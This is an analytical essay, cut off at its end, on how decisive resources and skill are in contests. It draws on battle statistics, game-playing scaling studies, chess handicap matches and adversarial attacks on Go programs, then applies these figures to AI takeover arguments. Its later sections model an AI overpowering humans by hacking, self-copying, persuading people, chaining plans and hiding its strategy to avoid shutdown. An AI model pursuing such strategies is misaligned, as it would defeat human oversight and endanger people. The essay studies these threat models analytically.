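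A side that can't settle for a draw also has reason to fight harder. Suppose the two sides are equally effective, one has ten times as much at stake, m is 1 and c is 2. In Goel and Goyal's model, each side commits 14% of its stake if draws favour the side with less at stake, and 4.5% if draws favour the side with more. The input ratio is 10 to 1 in both cases, so the extra effort uses up more of both sides' resources without changing the ratio.

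Vesperoni and Yıldızparlak consider draws that have some value for both sides. When one side is too poor to match the other, making a draw more valuable reduces total effort. A draw is more likely when the sides are evenly matched, so both want to narrow the gap. The poorer side can't commit any more, so the richer side commits less. An AI that valued a draw highly might hold back for this reason, but one that saw a draw as a defeat would not.

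A draw can also help whichever side is growing faster. Suppose an AI has half of humans' effective input, m is 1 and c is 2. The first conflict has a 20% chance of an AI victory, a 50% chance of a human victory and a 30% chance of a draw. If the sides fight again a year after each draw and their strengths never change, the AI eventually wins 29% of the time.

If the AI's effective input doubles every year while humans' stays the same, its chance of eventually winning rises to 38%. A draw in the first conflict would raise that chance to 59%, because the sides would be equal in the second conflict and the AI would be ahead in any later one. In that case, a truce would leave humans better off only if it lasted, or if they could use the time to slow the AI's growth or speed up their own.

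## How decisive have numbers and resources been in battles and wars?

One way to estimate m for armed conflict is to compare the strengths of armies with the results of their battles. Hwang did this in 2009 and got about 0.70 for battles in early modern Europe and 3.4 for battles in the Second World War.

The older set has 315 battles from Gaston Bodart's 1908 catalogue, which gives the winner, the loser and the number of soldiers on each side. Of these battles, 137 come from two wars that began in 1700 and 1701, although Hwang calls the whole set seventeenth-century. Half the armies had 15,000 soldiers or fewer, and the largest had 260,000. Hwang's estimates control for the armies and the war, so a generally superior army should distort the estimate of m less.

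For the Second World War, Hwang used 188 observations from Trevor Dupuy's data. The input is *combat power*, which adjusts a force's size for factors such as weapons, terrain and troop quality.

| | Early modern Europe | Second World War |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Soldiers | Combat power |
| m (standard error) | 0.70 (0.12) | 3.4 (0.68) |
| Stronger side wins at 1.1 to 1 | 52% | 58% |
| At 2 to 1 | 62% | 91% |
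| At 10 to 1 | 83% | 99.96% |
| Ratio needed for 99% | 685 | 3.8 |

The figure of 685 is an extrapolation far beyond the data. The smallest army in the older set had 1,000 soldiers, so no battle could have had a ratio above 260 to 1. The figure is also very sensitive to m. The 95% confidence interval for m runs from 0.47 to 0.94, so the ratio needed for a 99% chance of winning could be anywhere from about 130 to 18,000. For the Second World War, the same calculation gives a range of 2.6 to 9.

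The standard error of the wartime estimate may be too small. The combat-power ratios run from 1/7.54 to 7.54, with a median of 1. This symmetry suggests that the 188 observations are 94 battles, each counted twice, once from each side. If so, the standard error should be roughly 40% larger, though m would still be well above the older estimate.

### Whether the ratio or the gap predicts battles better

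Hwang also uses the older battles to compare the ratio form with the difference form. The best-fitting difference form has k = 0.0000198, so each extra 10,000 soldiers multiplies an army's odds by 1.22. Under this form, an army of 2,000 facing 1,000 would win only 50.5% of the time, compared with 62% under the ratio form.

The ratio form fits much better. The recorded results are about 300,000 times as probable under the best-fitting ratio form as under the best-fitting difference form. But the two forms predict the winner almost equally often, the ratio form in 213 of the 315 battles and the difference form in 206, so each is wrong about a third of the time.

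Hwang's integrated form includes both the difference form (ρ = 0) and the ratio form (ρ = 1), so estimating ρ shows which one fits the data better. The estimate is 1.13, with a standard error of 0.22. Without the seven battles in which an army had more than 100,000 soldiers, the estimate of ρ is almost exactly 1 and that of m is 0.75.

This is good evidence for the ratio form in battles of ordinary size, but it leaves the odds in enormous ones uncertain. If an army of 20,000 has a 62% chance of beating one of 10,000, the 95% confidence interval for ρ allows an army of 2 million anything from a 51% to an 87% chance of beating one of 1 million.

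### Why the two estimates are so far apart

Hirshleifer thought it a basic fact of warfare that being even slightly stronger than the enemy is a tremendous advantage. Hwang found this pattern only in the Second World War. In an even battle between armies of average size, 1,000 extra soldiers would have raised a side's chance of winning by about 0.8 percentage points in the older wars and 6 points in the Second World War, if combat power grew in proportion to numbers. (Hwang's own figure for the Second World War is four times as high, apparently because it omits a factor of one quarter.)

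War may really have become more decisive. Soldiers with accurate long-range weapons can concentrate their fire, which makes numbers count for more under Lanchester's square law. But moving from the linear law to the square law would only roughly double m, whereas the second estimate is nearly five times the first.

The inputs also differ. For the older data, Hwang knew only how many soldiers an army had, so its training, guns and position are mostly part of the noise. Dupuy's combat power counts many of these factors as input, which reduces the noise and raises m.

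Suppose that m was really 3.4 in both periods, with effective input measured properly, and that quality varied independently of numbers. For variation in quality alone to bring the estimate for numbers down to 0.70, an advantage of one standard deviation in quality would have to make an army about 12 times as effective as its opponent, which is hard to believe.

A standard deviation of about threefold would be enough if outnumbered armies tended to be better, so that an army outnumbered four to one was typically twice as effective per soldier. That is more plausible, because commanders of small, bad armies try to avoid battle. The difference in measurement could therefore explain much of the gap, but only if commanders chose their battles this way.

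Hindsight may also have inflated the wartime estimate. Jia and Skaperdas explain in *Technologies of Conflict* (2011) that the military historians who coded Dupuy's wider collection of battles already knew who had won, and may have been more likely to credit the winner with qualities such as high morale. The political scientists Reiter and Stam argued in 1998 that such a bias would make every quality strongly related to victory, whereas only a few were. This is reassuring about the data as a whole, but less so about leadership, which is hard to judge without looking at the result.

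### Leadership, morale and surprise

Rotte and Schmidt (2002), in *On the Production of Victory*, used Dupuy's data on battles from 1600 to 1973 to estimate the effects of numbers and other factors together. They concluded that superior numbers remained crucial throughout the period, despite other researchers' attention to technology. The table shows their estimates, which Jia and Skaperdas reproduce, for an attacker with about 2.2 times the defender's force.

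| Change in the attacker's favour | Increase in its chance of winning |
|---|---|
| Force ratio rises by 1 | 5 points |
| Surprise | 14 points |
| Better logistics | 20 points |
| Better military intelligence | 26 points |
| Better morale | 27 points |
| Better leadership | 45 points |

Leadership seems to matter far more than additional soldiers. The effect of numbers in Rotte and Schmidt's analysis corresponds to an m between about 0.45 and 0.7 if the attacker's chance of winning was between 50% and 80%. This is close to Hwang's estimate for the older battles, even though Rotte and Schmidt included leadership and morale separately. Accounting for quality therefore doesn't automatically produce a high m, which is some evidence that the Second World War really was more decisive or that combat power captures something these ratings miss.

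Rotte and Schmidt found no clear effect of better training or technology. This may be because armies in recorded battles usually had similar weapons, since countries copy what works. If so, the result doesn't show that a large technological lead is useless.

Reiter and Stam found that armies of more democratic states had better leadership and showed more initiative, but had no detectable advantage in morale, logistics or technology. Differences in democracy explained only about a tenth of the variation in leadership and initiative.

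The political scientist Stephen Biddle argued in *Military Power* (2004) that the outcome of modern battles depends heavily on *force employment*, meaning armies' doctrine and tactics for using their soldiers and weapons. In Hwang's summary of the argument, superior numbers can sometimes be almost irrelevant. Troops survive modern firepower by spreading out, using cover and moving only while their own side's fire suppresses the enemy. Defenders also need depth, with reserves behind the front line.

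One of Biddle's cases is Operation Goodwood in July 1944, when British forces attacked near Caen with more than 1,000 tanks and heavy air support but failed to break through a deep German defence. Another is the 1991 Gulf War, in which a coalition of about 795,000 troops defeated Iraq and lost roughly 240 of them to enemy action. Biddle argues that the coalition's advanced weapons were so deadly because Iraqi troops made mistakes that exposed them.

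If Biddle is right, an army's effectiveness multiplier depends on how its enemy fights as well as on its own equipment. The same tank might count for ten enemy tanks against troops who dig in badly and for two against troops who hide well. An AI's weapons would likewise be less effective against humans who knew how to hide from them, and the AI's advantage would grow if it was better than any human commander at noticing mistakes.

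### From winning battles to winning wars

Even a low m for battles could make wars quite decisive. In *Clausewitz on Auctions*, Häfner (2012) models a war as a series of battles that ends when one side has won n more battles than the other. Each side sends a randomly chosen fighter to each battle. Fighters differ in how much they care about winning the war, and neither fighter in a battle knows how much the other cares. The fighter whose effort multiplied by material strength is greater always wins the battle.

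In this model, all the uncertainty comes from not knowing how determined the enemy is. A side's odds of winning each battle equal its advantage in material strength times its advantage in motivation, where motivation means the most that any of its fighters might care. A side with twice the material strength and half the motivation therefore has an even chance. If winning the war requires a lead of n battles, a side's odds of winning it are its odds in a single battle raised to the power n, as in other contests that require a fixed lead.

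In Häfner's model, winning a battle doesn't make the next one easier, unlike in Deng and colleagues' model, where two contestants fight every battle themselves. As the war moves towards one side or the other, both fighters' efforts change by the same proportion. They try hardest when the stronger side is close to losing the war, because the weaker side is unlikely to get such a good chance again.

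If Hwang's m of 0.70 applied to every battle and winning a war required a lead of five battles, m for the whole war would be 3.5. A side with a 2 to 1 advantage would win 62% of battles but 92% of wars. This suggests that total resources should predict the winners of wars well.

### Why the standard measure of power predicts so badly

Political scientists usually compare countries' power with the *capability ratio*. It is based on an index that averages each country's share of the world's population, urban population, soldiers, military spending, energy use, and iron and steel production. *Prediction, Proxies, and Power* (Carroll and Kenkel, 2019) finds that this ratio is barely better than random guessing at predicting how militarised disputes between states end.

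Carroll and Kenkel then used machine learning to build a better measure from the same data. They based the way the data are combined on the outcomes of past disputes, rather than fixing the weights in advance. Their score predicts outcomes about ten times as well as the capability ratio. When they substituted it for the ratio in 18 earlier studies, it usually improved the statistical models' fit, including on data that hadn't been used to estimate them.

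The raw figures behind the capability ratio contained much more information about who would win than the ratio captured, so its failure doesn't show that resources hardly matter. The choice of formula could matter just as much in a comparison between AI and humans, where nobody knows how to weigh computing power against factories or soldiers.

Counting population as power may be misleading, because people also use up resources. The online textbook chapter *The Balance of Power and War* describes an alternative measure that Anders, Fariss and Markowitz proposed in 2020, which subtracts the cost of the population's bare subsistence from a country's economic output. Suppose two countries each produce $100 billion a year, but one has 100 million people and the other 10 million. If subsistence costs $700 per person per year, the larger country has $30 billion left to spend on war or anything else,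 and the smaller one has $93 billion.

But better weights can't solve every problem, because many disputes involve only threats or end in stalemate, and a country may back down over a minor issue even though it would win a war. The capability ratio's poor record at predicting disputes is therefore weak evidence about total war, in which both sides commit everything they have.

*Modeling “Effectiveness” in International Relations* uses the Bradley–Terry model to infer states' abilities from the results of conflicts between them, without choosing a formula for resources. These abilities are less useful for estimating m because each one combines resources, skill and determination, and doesn't show how much a given advantage in any one of them is worth.

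### When the much stronger side loses

The weaker side has won some very unequal wars. In *How the Weak Win Wars* (2001), the political scientist Ivan Arreguín-Toft studied about 200 conflicts from 1800 to 1998 in which one side had at least ten times the other's material power. The stronger side won about 71% of them. Its success rate fell from 88% in the first half of the nineteenth century to 45% after 1950.

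At face value, winning 71% of the time with at least a tenfold advantage implies that m is no higher than 0.38. But Arreguín-Toft measured power by multiplying a side's armed forces by its population, so a side with just over three times the soldiers and three times the population counts as ten times as powerful. If the threefold advantage is the right one to use, the upper limit for m rises to 0.77.

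Arreguín-Toft attributed many of the upsets to strategy. A *direct* strategy aims to destroy the enemy's armed forces, and an *indirect* one, such as guerrilla warfare, aims to destroy its will to fight. The stronger side won 76% of the time when both sides used the same kind of strategy, but the weaker side won 63% of the time when one used a direct strategy and the other an indirect one. A guerrilla army that avoids open battle prolongs the war, and the stronger side may decide that winning isn't worth more fighting.

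These figures probably overstate how well a randomly chosen weak side would do. A country that expects a hopeless war has good reason to surrender before it starts, so in a disproportionate share of recorded wars, the weaker side had some special reason for hope. A weak side with rough terrain or a foreign weapons supplier may also be more likely both to choose guerrilla warfare and to win.

In many of these wars, the stronger side also had much less at stake. The United States left Vietnam with its territory and most of its military power intact. Since a larger stake can make up for lower effectiveness, such a defeat shows that the stronger side used only a small part of its power, not that power doesn't matter.

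Guerrillas beat a distant power by making it want to withdraw. Humans would be much less likely to outlast an AI this way if the AI needed the same territory and machines as they do, or if it expected them to shut it down if it stopped fighting.

### What military history says about intelligence

None of these studies measured how intelligent the two sides were. In Rotte and Schmidt's estimates, "intelligence" means information about the enemy. The closest things in the data to what a more intelligent side might bring are better planning, tactics and leadership, and each study treats them differently. They are mostly noise when the input is the number of soldiers, but count as part of effective input when the measure adjusts for quality.

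The effect of leadership shows why it is hard to turn such evidence into a multiplier. Suppose better leadership raises an attacker's chance of winning from 30% to 75%, the same 45-point increase that Rotte and Schmidt found. The attacker's odds then rise sevenfold, which is equivalent to having 16 times as many soldiers if m is 0.70, or 1.8 times the combat power if m is 3.4.

An estimate of m therefore applies only to the measure of strength it was estimated from. Someone who knows only that an AI controls ten times as many robots as humans have soldiers should use an m estimated from numbers, such as 0.70, which gives the AI an 83% chance of winning. Using 3.4 would raise this to 99.96%, which would make sense only if the tenfold advantage also took skill, weapons and position into account. In that case, 0.70 would be too low, because it would attribute to luck the differences that the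 forecaster had already measured.

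## How decisive are skill and computing power in games?

Games allow much cleaner estimates of m than wars do, because programs can play each other thousands of times and researchers know how much computing power went into each one. Competitive games also already have a contest success function, the *Elo rating* system, which chess organisations use to rank players.

If one player's rating is D points above another's, the Elo formula gives the higher-rated player an expected score of

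p1 = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as one half. In a game without draws, this is the probability of winning, and the odds are 10^(D/400).

| Rating gap (D) | Odds | Higher-rated player wins |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.8 to 1 | 64% |
| 200 | 3.2 to 1 | 76% |
| 400 | 10 to 1 | 91% |
| 800 | 100 to 1 | 99% |
| 1,200 | 1,000 to 1 | 99.9% |

The Elo formula is the difference form with ratings as the inputs and k = 0.0058. It is also the ratio form with m = 1 if the inputs are the players' strengths in Zermelo's model of chess. This *playing strength* rises tenfold for every 400 rating points.

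Ratings also give a value of m for any input that makes a player better. If a tenfold increase in the input adds S points to a player's rating, it multiplies the player's odds by 10^(S/400). In the ratio form, the same increase multiplies the odds by 10^m, so m = S/400. An input that adds 400 points per tenfold increase has an m of 1, and one that adds 200 has an m of 0.5.

### Computing power in Hex

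Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured this for Hex, a game in which each player tries to build a chain of pieces connecting two opposite sides of the board. Jones trained about 200 models with AlphaZero, which trains a neural network by having it play against itself. The boards ranged from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9, and the networks ranged from a single neuron to eight layers of 1,024 neurons each. Jones saved 2,800 snapshots of the models during training and had them play about 700 million games.

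Ten times as much training compute (the number of calculations used in training) added about 500 Elo points, so m was about 1.25. Jones summarised the result as a program needing about twice its opponent's compute to win two thirds of the time, which would make m equal to 1. With m = 1.25, a program with twice its opponent's compute wins 70% of games.

The mismatch hardly matters for close contests, but it grows with extrapolation. A program would need 99 times its opponent's compute to win 99% of games if m is 1, but only 40 times if m is 1.25. Jones noticed that the two-thirds figure matches a contest in which the best of many random draws wins, but warned that this might be a coincidence. The measured slope is somewhat too steep for that model.

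A program can also use more compute during a game to search further ahead. Jones found that ten times as much training could replace about 15 times as much search. If 15 times as much search is worth 500 points, m for search is about 1.06.

These values apply only between two plateaus. With too little training, a program plays no better than chance, and slightly more compute makes no difference. The best programs matched MoHex, which plays perfectly on boards of up to 9 × 9. No program can beat a perfect player more than half the time when the players take turns going first, so more compute can't raise the win rate any further.

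The compute needed to reach the upper plateau, where play is perfect, rose about sevenfold each time the Hex board grew by one row and column. If that trend continued, perfect play on a 19 × 19 board would take about 280 million times as much compute as on a 9 × 9 one. Real conflicts are vastly more complicated than Hex, so this plateau gives little reason to expect that extra intelligence would soon stop helping in them.

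### Other games and other tasks

Computing power seems to be less decisive in some other games. In *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, Neumann and Gros (2022) trained AlphaZero programs to play Connect Four and Pentago, a game where players try to line up five pieces on a board with rotating quarters. They found an m of 0.55 for training compute in both games. For neural network size, m was 0.88 in Connect Four and 0.87 in Pentago when training time wasn't a constraint.

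Zheng, Lyle and colleagues at Google DeepMind applied the same method to two single-player video games in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026). They had programs attempt the same levels separately and counted the one with the higher score as the winner. Ten times as much training compute added 241 points in Starpilot and 224 in Craftax.

| Game | Input | m | Wins with 10 times the input | Input ratio needed for 99% |
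|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hex | Training compute | 1.25 | 95% | 40 |
| Hex | Search during play | 1.06 | 92% | 75 |
| Connect Four, Pentago | Network size | 0.88 | 88% | 190 |
| Starpilot | Training compute | 0.60 | 80% | 2,100 |
| Craftax | Training compute | 0.56 | 78% | 3,700 |
| Connect Four, Pentago | Training compute | 0.55 | 78% | 4,300 |

The last column ignores the plateaus, which could make 99% unreachable in a simple game. The values of m are closer to the 0.70 that Hwang found for soldiers in early modern battles than to the 3.4 for combat power in the Second World War. Within each study, the programs used the same training method and differed mainly in scale, so the estimates leave out any advantage from better methods.

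Nobody has fully explained why m is more than twice as high in Hex as in Connect Four. Neumann and Gros suggested that the difference might come from the games themselves, or from how the networks were enlarged. Jones made networks both deeper and wider, while Neumann and Gros only made them wider.

Neumann and Gros later studied how often each board position occurs in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024). A few positions come up constantly and most are very rare, and the programs learned the common ones best. When they changed how randomly the programs chose moves in Connect Four, both the frequencies of positions and the value of m for network size changed. This suggests that m depends partly on how often a player meets situations that only a larger network has learned to handle. They acknowledge that there is still no complete theory.

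They also found two games, checkers and Oware, in which networks above a certain size played worse. In Oware, the largest networks became better at judging positions near the end of the game, where good moves are easy to find, but lost what they had learned about openings. More compute can therefore make play worse if the training method uses it badly.

AI agents that work on open-ended problems show diminishing returns too. *When Agents Slow Down* (Liu, Mang and colleagues, 2026) tested four agents, including Codex and Claude Code, on 14 problems such as making code run faster on graphics chips. It rated each agent's best solution so far against solutions found with more or less computing. The benchmark was to make independent attempts and keep the best, which has an m of 1, like other searches for the best idea. Several agents beat this benchmark at first because they learned from earlier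 attempts, but all four had fallen below it by the largest budgets.

The best human contestants showed the opposite pattern in programming contests that lasted 10 to 14 days. Each doubling of the time they had worked added more rating points than the last. In one contest, the top ten humans eventually overtook agents that had run for up to three days. However, Liu and colleagues chose these people for finishing at the top, which favours contestants who improved late. This is good evidence that some people keep learning for days, but it probably exaggerates how typical they are.

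How an agent uses its compute can matter as much as how much it has. On one packing problem, Liu and colleagues found that splitting a fixed budget into three sessions gained 264 points over one long session, equivalent to winning 82% of the time against it. If m for compute is 1, the split raised the agent's effectiveness multiplier about 4.6-fold.

### What a handicap reveals

Extra playing strength soon makes almost no difference to a program's results against people. Suppose a human has a playing strength of 1, a cheap chess program has 1,000 and an expensive one has a million. The programs beat the human 99.9% and 99.9999% of the time, a difference nobody would notice in a normal match. Yet the expensive program beats the cheap one 99.9% of the time. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, point out that any budget smartphone can now beat the world chess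 champion, so better programs have little left to gain against humans.

Chess players have long dealt with mismatches by removing some of the stronger player's pieces. They call this giving *odds*, but this section calls it a handicap to avoid confusion with the odds of winning. A handicap makes the contest close enough for a few games to be informative. If a human loses all 100 games to a program without a handicap, the program's odds of winning could be a hundred to one or a billion to one. If the human wins half the games when the program starts without a rook, the missing rook roughly cancels the difference in skill.

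In one informal experiment, an amateur with an estimated rating of 1,100 played Stockfish 14, a chess program with an estimated rating of 3,549. The gap implies odds of 1.3 million to 1 in Stockfish's favor when both sides start with all their pieces. But when Stockfish started without its queen, the amateur won nine games out of ten. Without its two bishops, Stockfish won about half the time. Without one rook, it won nearly every game, and the amateur needed about 50 attempts to win once.

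The amateur concluded that a large enough advantage in resources can defeat a vastly more intelligent opponent. This is true in general, but the experiment greatly underestimates how well a program can play from behind. Stockfish chooses its moves assuming its opponent will find the best replies, so from a losing position it tends to delay defeat instead of setting traps that an amateur would fall into.

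Developers of another program, Leela Chess Zero, have built versions specifically to play people at a handicap. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025), a human needs to be close to International Master level, a rating of about 2,400, to break even in fast games against Leela without its queen. With the same handicap, Stockfish's results against the amateur correspond to a rating of only about 700. The conditions weren't identical, but most of the difference probably comes from Leela's ability to exploit human mistakes.

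An AI's record in even contests may therefore be a poor guide to how it would perform from a weaker position. However, Leela's developers have improved these versions over more than a million games against people. An AI planning to seize power would have much less opportunity to practise.

### How strong players do against Leela

| Handicap | Opponents | Time for each player | Result for Leela |
|---|---|---|---|
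| Knight | Hikaru Nakamura | Blitz | Won 14–2 |
| Rook | Hikaru Nakamura | 3 minutes + 2 seconds a move | Won 9.5–4.5 |
| Rook | 17 players, average rating about 2,170 | 90 minutes + 30 seconds a move | 18 wins, 8 draws, 5 losses |
| Queen for a knight | Jeffery Xiong | Mostly 3 minutes + 1 second a move | Lost 14–20 |

Nakamura is one of the world's best blitz players. Kaufman, a grandmaster who helps run Leela's handicap games, reports in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* that Nakamura expected the extra rook to make more of a difference. Kaufman adds that an earlier match with an extra queen and even less time was drawn, and that better hardware may have helped Leela in the rook match.

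The games with 90 minutes each took place in Jerusalem in November 2025. Leela moved at blitz speed, playing up to 12 games at once on a single graphics card. Everyone who won had an accuracy of at least 97%, according to a program that checks each move. Kaufman estimates that at this speed Leela would be evenly matched without a rook against a player rated about 2,400, or without a knight against one rated about 2,600.

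In the most recent of these challenges, Leela gave up its queen for one of its opponent's knights, and the first strong titled player to finish ahead over 30 games would win $300. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that several grandmasters and at least nine International Masters failed. Only Xiong, whose blitz rating is above 2,700, succeeded, despite a losing record on the first day.

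More time helps humans a lot. Leela's results without a rook correspond to a rating of 2,909 in blitz games against top grandmasters, but only 2,321 in the slow games in Jerusalem. In a 60-move game, the slow format gives each player 120 minutes instead of 5, or 24 times as long. If the extra time explains this roughly 600-point gap, m for human thinking time is about 1.1. The estimate falls to about 0.9 if we count only the titled players in Jerusalem, against whom Leela performed better. In a conflict with a much faster AI, a shortage of thinking time could therefore reduce humans' odds of winning about as much as a proportionally equal shortage of people or money would if m were 1 for those resources.

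### Why extra pieces count for so much

A handicap also shows how decisive resources are when skill is equal. Suppose Leela's rating in even games is 3,500, similar to Stockfish's. If a player rated 2,400 breaks even against Leela with an extra rook, the rook makes up for a gap of 1,100 points, which corresponds to odds of about 560 to 1.

By the usual count, in which a pawn is worth 1, a rook 5 and a queen 9, each side starts with 39 points of material. A side missing a rook has 34, so its opponent has only 15% more. m has to be about 46 for a 15% advantage to produce odds of 560 to 1. In Hex, a player trained with 15% more compute wins only about 54% of games.

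This figure is very rough, because Kaufman thinks the usual piece values don't apply at the start of a game. But any reasonable count gives a high m. Chess involves little luck, and a player who is slightly ahead can exchange pieces until the opponent has almost nothing left. An extra piece is a small advantage at ten against nine but often decisive at one against none.

In chess, m is above 40 for pieces and about 1 for compute, if a tenfold increase in compute adds about 400 rating points, as it does for thinking time. A thousandfold advantage in computing power would then be worth about as much as a rook. Arguments about AI that use chess therefore depend on whether humanity's greater resources are more like extra computing power or extra pieces.

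A handicap is also worth more to a stronger player. A master with an extra rook would expect to beat another master almost every time, while a beginner might soon lose the rook. Skill and resources multiply each other to some extent, and people who didn't understand the conflict they were in could waste a large advantage.

### Draws near perfect play

In a game where perfect play leads to a draw, a weaker player doesn't have to match a stronger one to avoid losing. Anyone who has learned tic-tac-toe can draw with any AI, however intelligent. Many people believe chess is also a draw with perfect play, and the best chess programs draw most of their games against each other.

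Elo ratings can make a player's superiority look small in games that often end in draws. If one side wins 10% of games and draws the rest, its expected score is 55%, which corresponds to a rating gap of only 35 points. The formula would predict that the weaker side does better 45% of the time, although it never wins. If the weaker side needs only a draw, it succeeds 90% of the time.

A person can avoid losing at tic-tac-toe, however capable the opponent, because the game has few enough possible moves to learn a correct reply to each one. Humans can't count on this in a real conflict, because in most conflicts nobody knows all the possible moves, let alone the correct replies.

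### Amateurs who beat superhuman Go programs

The Elo formula, like the additive form in general, implies that odds multiply along a chain, so a player who usually beats a champion should easily beat anyone the champion beats. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave et al., 2022) reports a striking exception.

Researchers trained a program, called an adversary, to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go. The adversary practised against a fixed copy of KataGo and could check how KataGo's neural network would respond to any position. Its training used less than 14% of the compute used to train KataGo, but it won more than 97% of games against a version of KataGo that was far better than any human.

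The adversary isn't a good Go player. It lures KataGo into forming a ring of stones and then captures the whole ring, a danger KataGo doesn't detect until too late. *Human games*, a page of records from the project, lists two wins over the adversary by one of the researchers, a Go novice. The Elo formula would therefore make the novice an overwhelming favourite against KataGo.

Engadget's *Human convincingly beats AI at Go with help from a bot* reports that Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, used the same trick to win 14 of 15 games against KataGo without computer help during play.

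More search helped KataGo surprisingly little. The adversary won about 97% of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, and still won 72% when it examined ten million. KataGo's odds improved only about 13-fold for 2,400 times as much search, which gives an m of 0.32. At that rate, KataGo would have to increase its search by another factor of over 20 million to win 99% of games.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences:

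- KataGo's developer added positions with the dangerous rings to its training. The improved program beat the original adversary, but a new one won 56% of games even when KataGo examined 65,536 positions per move.
- The researchers trained KataGo and an adversary against each other for nine rounds. KataGo learned to beat all the earlier adversaries, but a new one, trained with less than 5% as much compute as KataGo, won 81% of games at a lower level of search.
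- They replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a different one, a vision transformer. The same kind of attack still worked.

These results are strong evidence that a player can be highly skilled on average and still have a weakness that a much less capable opponent can exploit. They are weaker evidence that humans could find such a weakness in time. The attackers had a copy of their opponent that never changed, and they could lose thousands of practice games without consequence. In a real conflict, humans might get only one serious attack on an AI, and the AI could change its behaviour afterwards. It could also look for similar weaknesses in people.

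### Forecasting tournaments

Chess and Go involve hardly any luck apart from the players' own mistakes. Forecasting tournaments involve much more, because a bad forecast can score well when an unlikely event happens. Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening, and one forecaster says 70% while another says 60%. The better forecaster scores higher on that question 70% of the time. Over 100 similar, independent questions, the better forecaster has the better total score about 84% of the time under a standard scoring rule.

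AI systems have recently caught up with the best human forecasters. *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (AFP, 2026) reports that AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest that no AI had won before. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Ben Wilson, 2026) describes a separate comparison on questions from May to August 2026, in which ten professional forecasters led the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. In spring 2025, the professionals had led by 20 points.

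A tie doesn't show how decisive forecasting skill is, because two equally skilled sides have even odds whatever m is. Estimating m would require forecasters whose skill differs by a known amount. But the earlier 20-point lead shows that a difference in skill can be visible despite luck if there are enough questions.

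## What do arguments about AI takeover and AI races assume about decisiveness?

A common argument that AI could take over compares humanity to someone playing chess against Magnus Carlsen. AISafety.info points out that you can predict Carlsen will win without being able to predict his moves. The same could be true of a superintelligence, as long as the real world offers a large and complex enough range of strategies to search.

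Chess players start with equal pieces, and luck hardly matters. The comparison therefore assumes equal resources and little noise, as well as a large gap in skill. The Elo formula gives a grandmaster rated 2,800 odds of 100,000 to 1 of beating a beginner rated 800. An AI that was 100,000 times as effective as humans per unit of resources would have the same odds in a conflict if m were 1 and resources were equal. The table shows the odds for other values of m and for unequal resources.

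| Humans' resources compared with the AI's | AI wins, m = 1 | AI wins, m = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 99.999% | 95% |
| 1,000 times as large | 99% | 76% |
| 1 million times as large | 9% | 36% |

People who reply that the world is too noisy for intelligence to dominate are claiming that m is low. A low m alone isn't very reassuring, because an AI with equal resources still wins 95% of the time when m is 0.25. Patel and Ball argue in different ways that power depends mostly on resources, which amounts to claiming that R (here, the AI's effective input divided by humans') starts out low.

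People often give both replies together, but the replies can work against each other because noise helps the weaker side. If humans have a million times the AI's resources, noise raises the AI's chance of winning from 9% to 36%.

### The best answers on each side

The best answer to the claim about noise is that an AI might not have to risk everything on one contest. With m = 0.25, a side with a tenfold advantage wins only 64% of single rounds, but it wins 99.7% of series that end when one side leads by ten wins. An AI that gained money, access and allies in many small steps might therefore depend less on luck. Critics can respond that the AI may not survive its first defeat, since people who caught it stealing money might shut it down everywhere. They can also respond that it may have a hidden flaw, as the Go programs did.

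AISafety.info argues that an AI could acquire the resources it lacks by building wealth, persuading or paying people to help, hacking into devices and copying itself onto other computers. Satoshi Nakamoto, the anonymous inventor of Bitcoin, made billions in a way that did not require being human. But an AI would enter each of these contests with few resources, and it might have to win several of them.

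AISafety.info suggests that a superintelligence could chain takeover strategies and pursue many at once. Chaining lowers the chance of success, since a plan with five steps that each work 90% of the time works only 59% of the time. Pursuing several plans raises the chance that at least one works, to 93% for three independent plans of this kind. The 93% figure would be too high if one failed plan alerted humans to the others.

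AISafety.info also argues that humans would defeat the world's chimpanzees even if there were as many chimpanzees as humans, although chimpanzees are physically stronger. This is good evidence that intelligence can outweigh strength. However, humans would bring guns and vehicles that took many generations to develop, and an unarmed person might well lose to a chimpanzee. The example therefore gives more support to the claim that an AI would win if it had time to build its own tools than to the claim that a newly created AI would win.

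Ismail (2022), in *Exploring the Constraints on Artificial General Intelligence*, proves that no machine can be superhuman if a rational human can see the machine's strategy and the machine can't perfectly predict the human's. A superhuman machine is defined as one that, among other things, outperforms humans in some two-player games and is never outperformed by humans in any. Seeing the machine's strategy is like consulting a chess engine during a game, so it brings R down to about 1. But an AI planning a takeover would have a strong reason to hide its strategy.

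### Leads that keep growing

Some arguments depend much more on how fast R grows than on m. *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2026) sorts experts' views into three groups. The dominance doctrine predicts that whoever first builds superintelligence will be able to overpower everyone else. The extinction doctrine predicts similarly powerful AI that nobody will be able to control. The replacement doctrine predicts that AI will take over many human tasks without letting one actor prevail over all the others.

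According to Amadori and colleagues, adherents of the dominance doctrine commonly believe that AI will automate AI research, after which even a small lead will grow until nobody can catch up. If the leader's R over its rival starts at 1.1 and doubles every month, it will exceed 1,100 after ten months, and the leader would then win 97% of conflicts even if m were only 0.5. If m were 2, the leader would reach 97% in under three months. With growth this fast, m would affect only how soon the leader became dominant.

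However, if both sides double their capabilities every month, the gap between them grows while their ratio R stays at 1.1, so the leader's odds improve in the difference form but not in the ratio form. The argument for an insurmountable lead therefore needs either a reason why the leader would grow faster than its rivals or a reason to prefer the difference form.

### Races in which any lead wins

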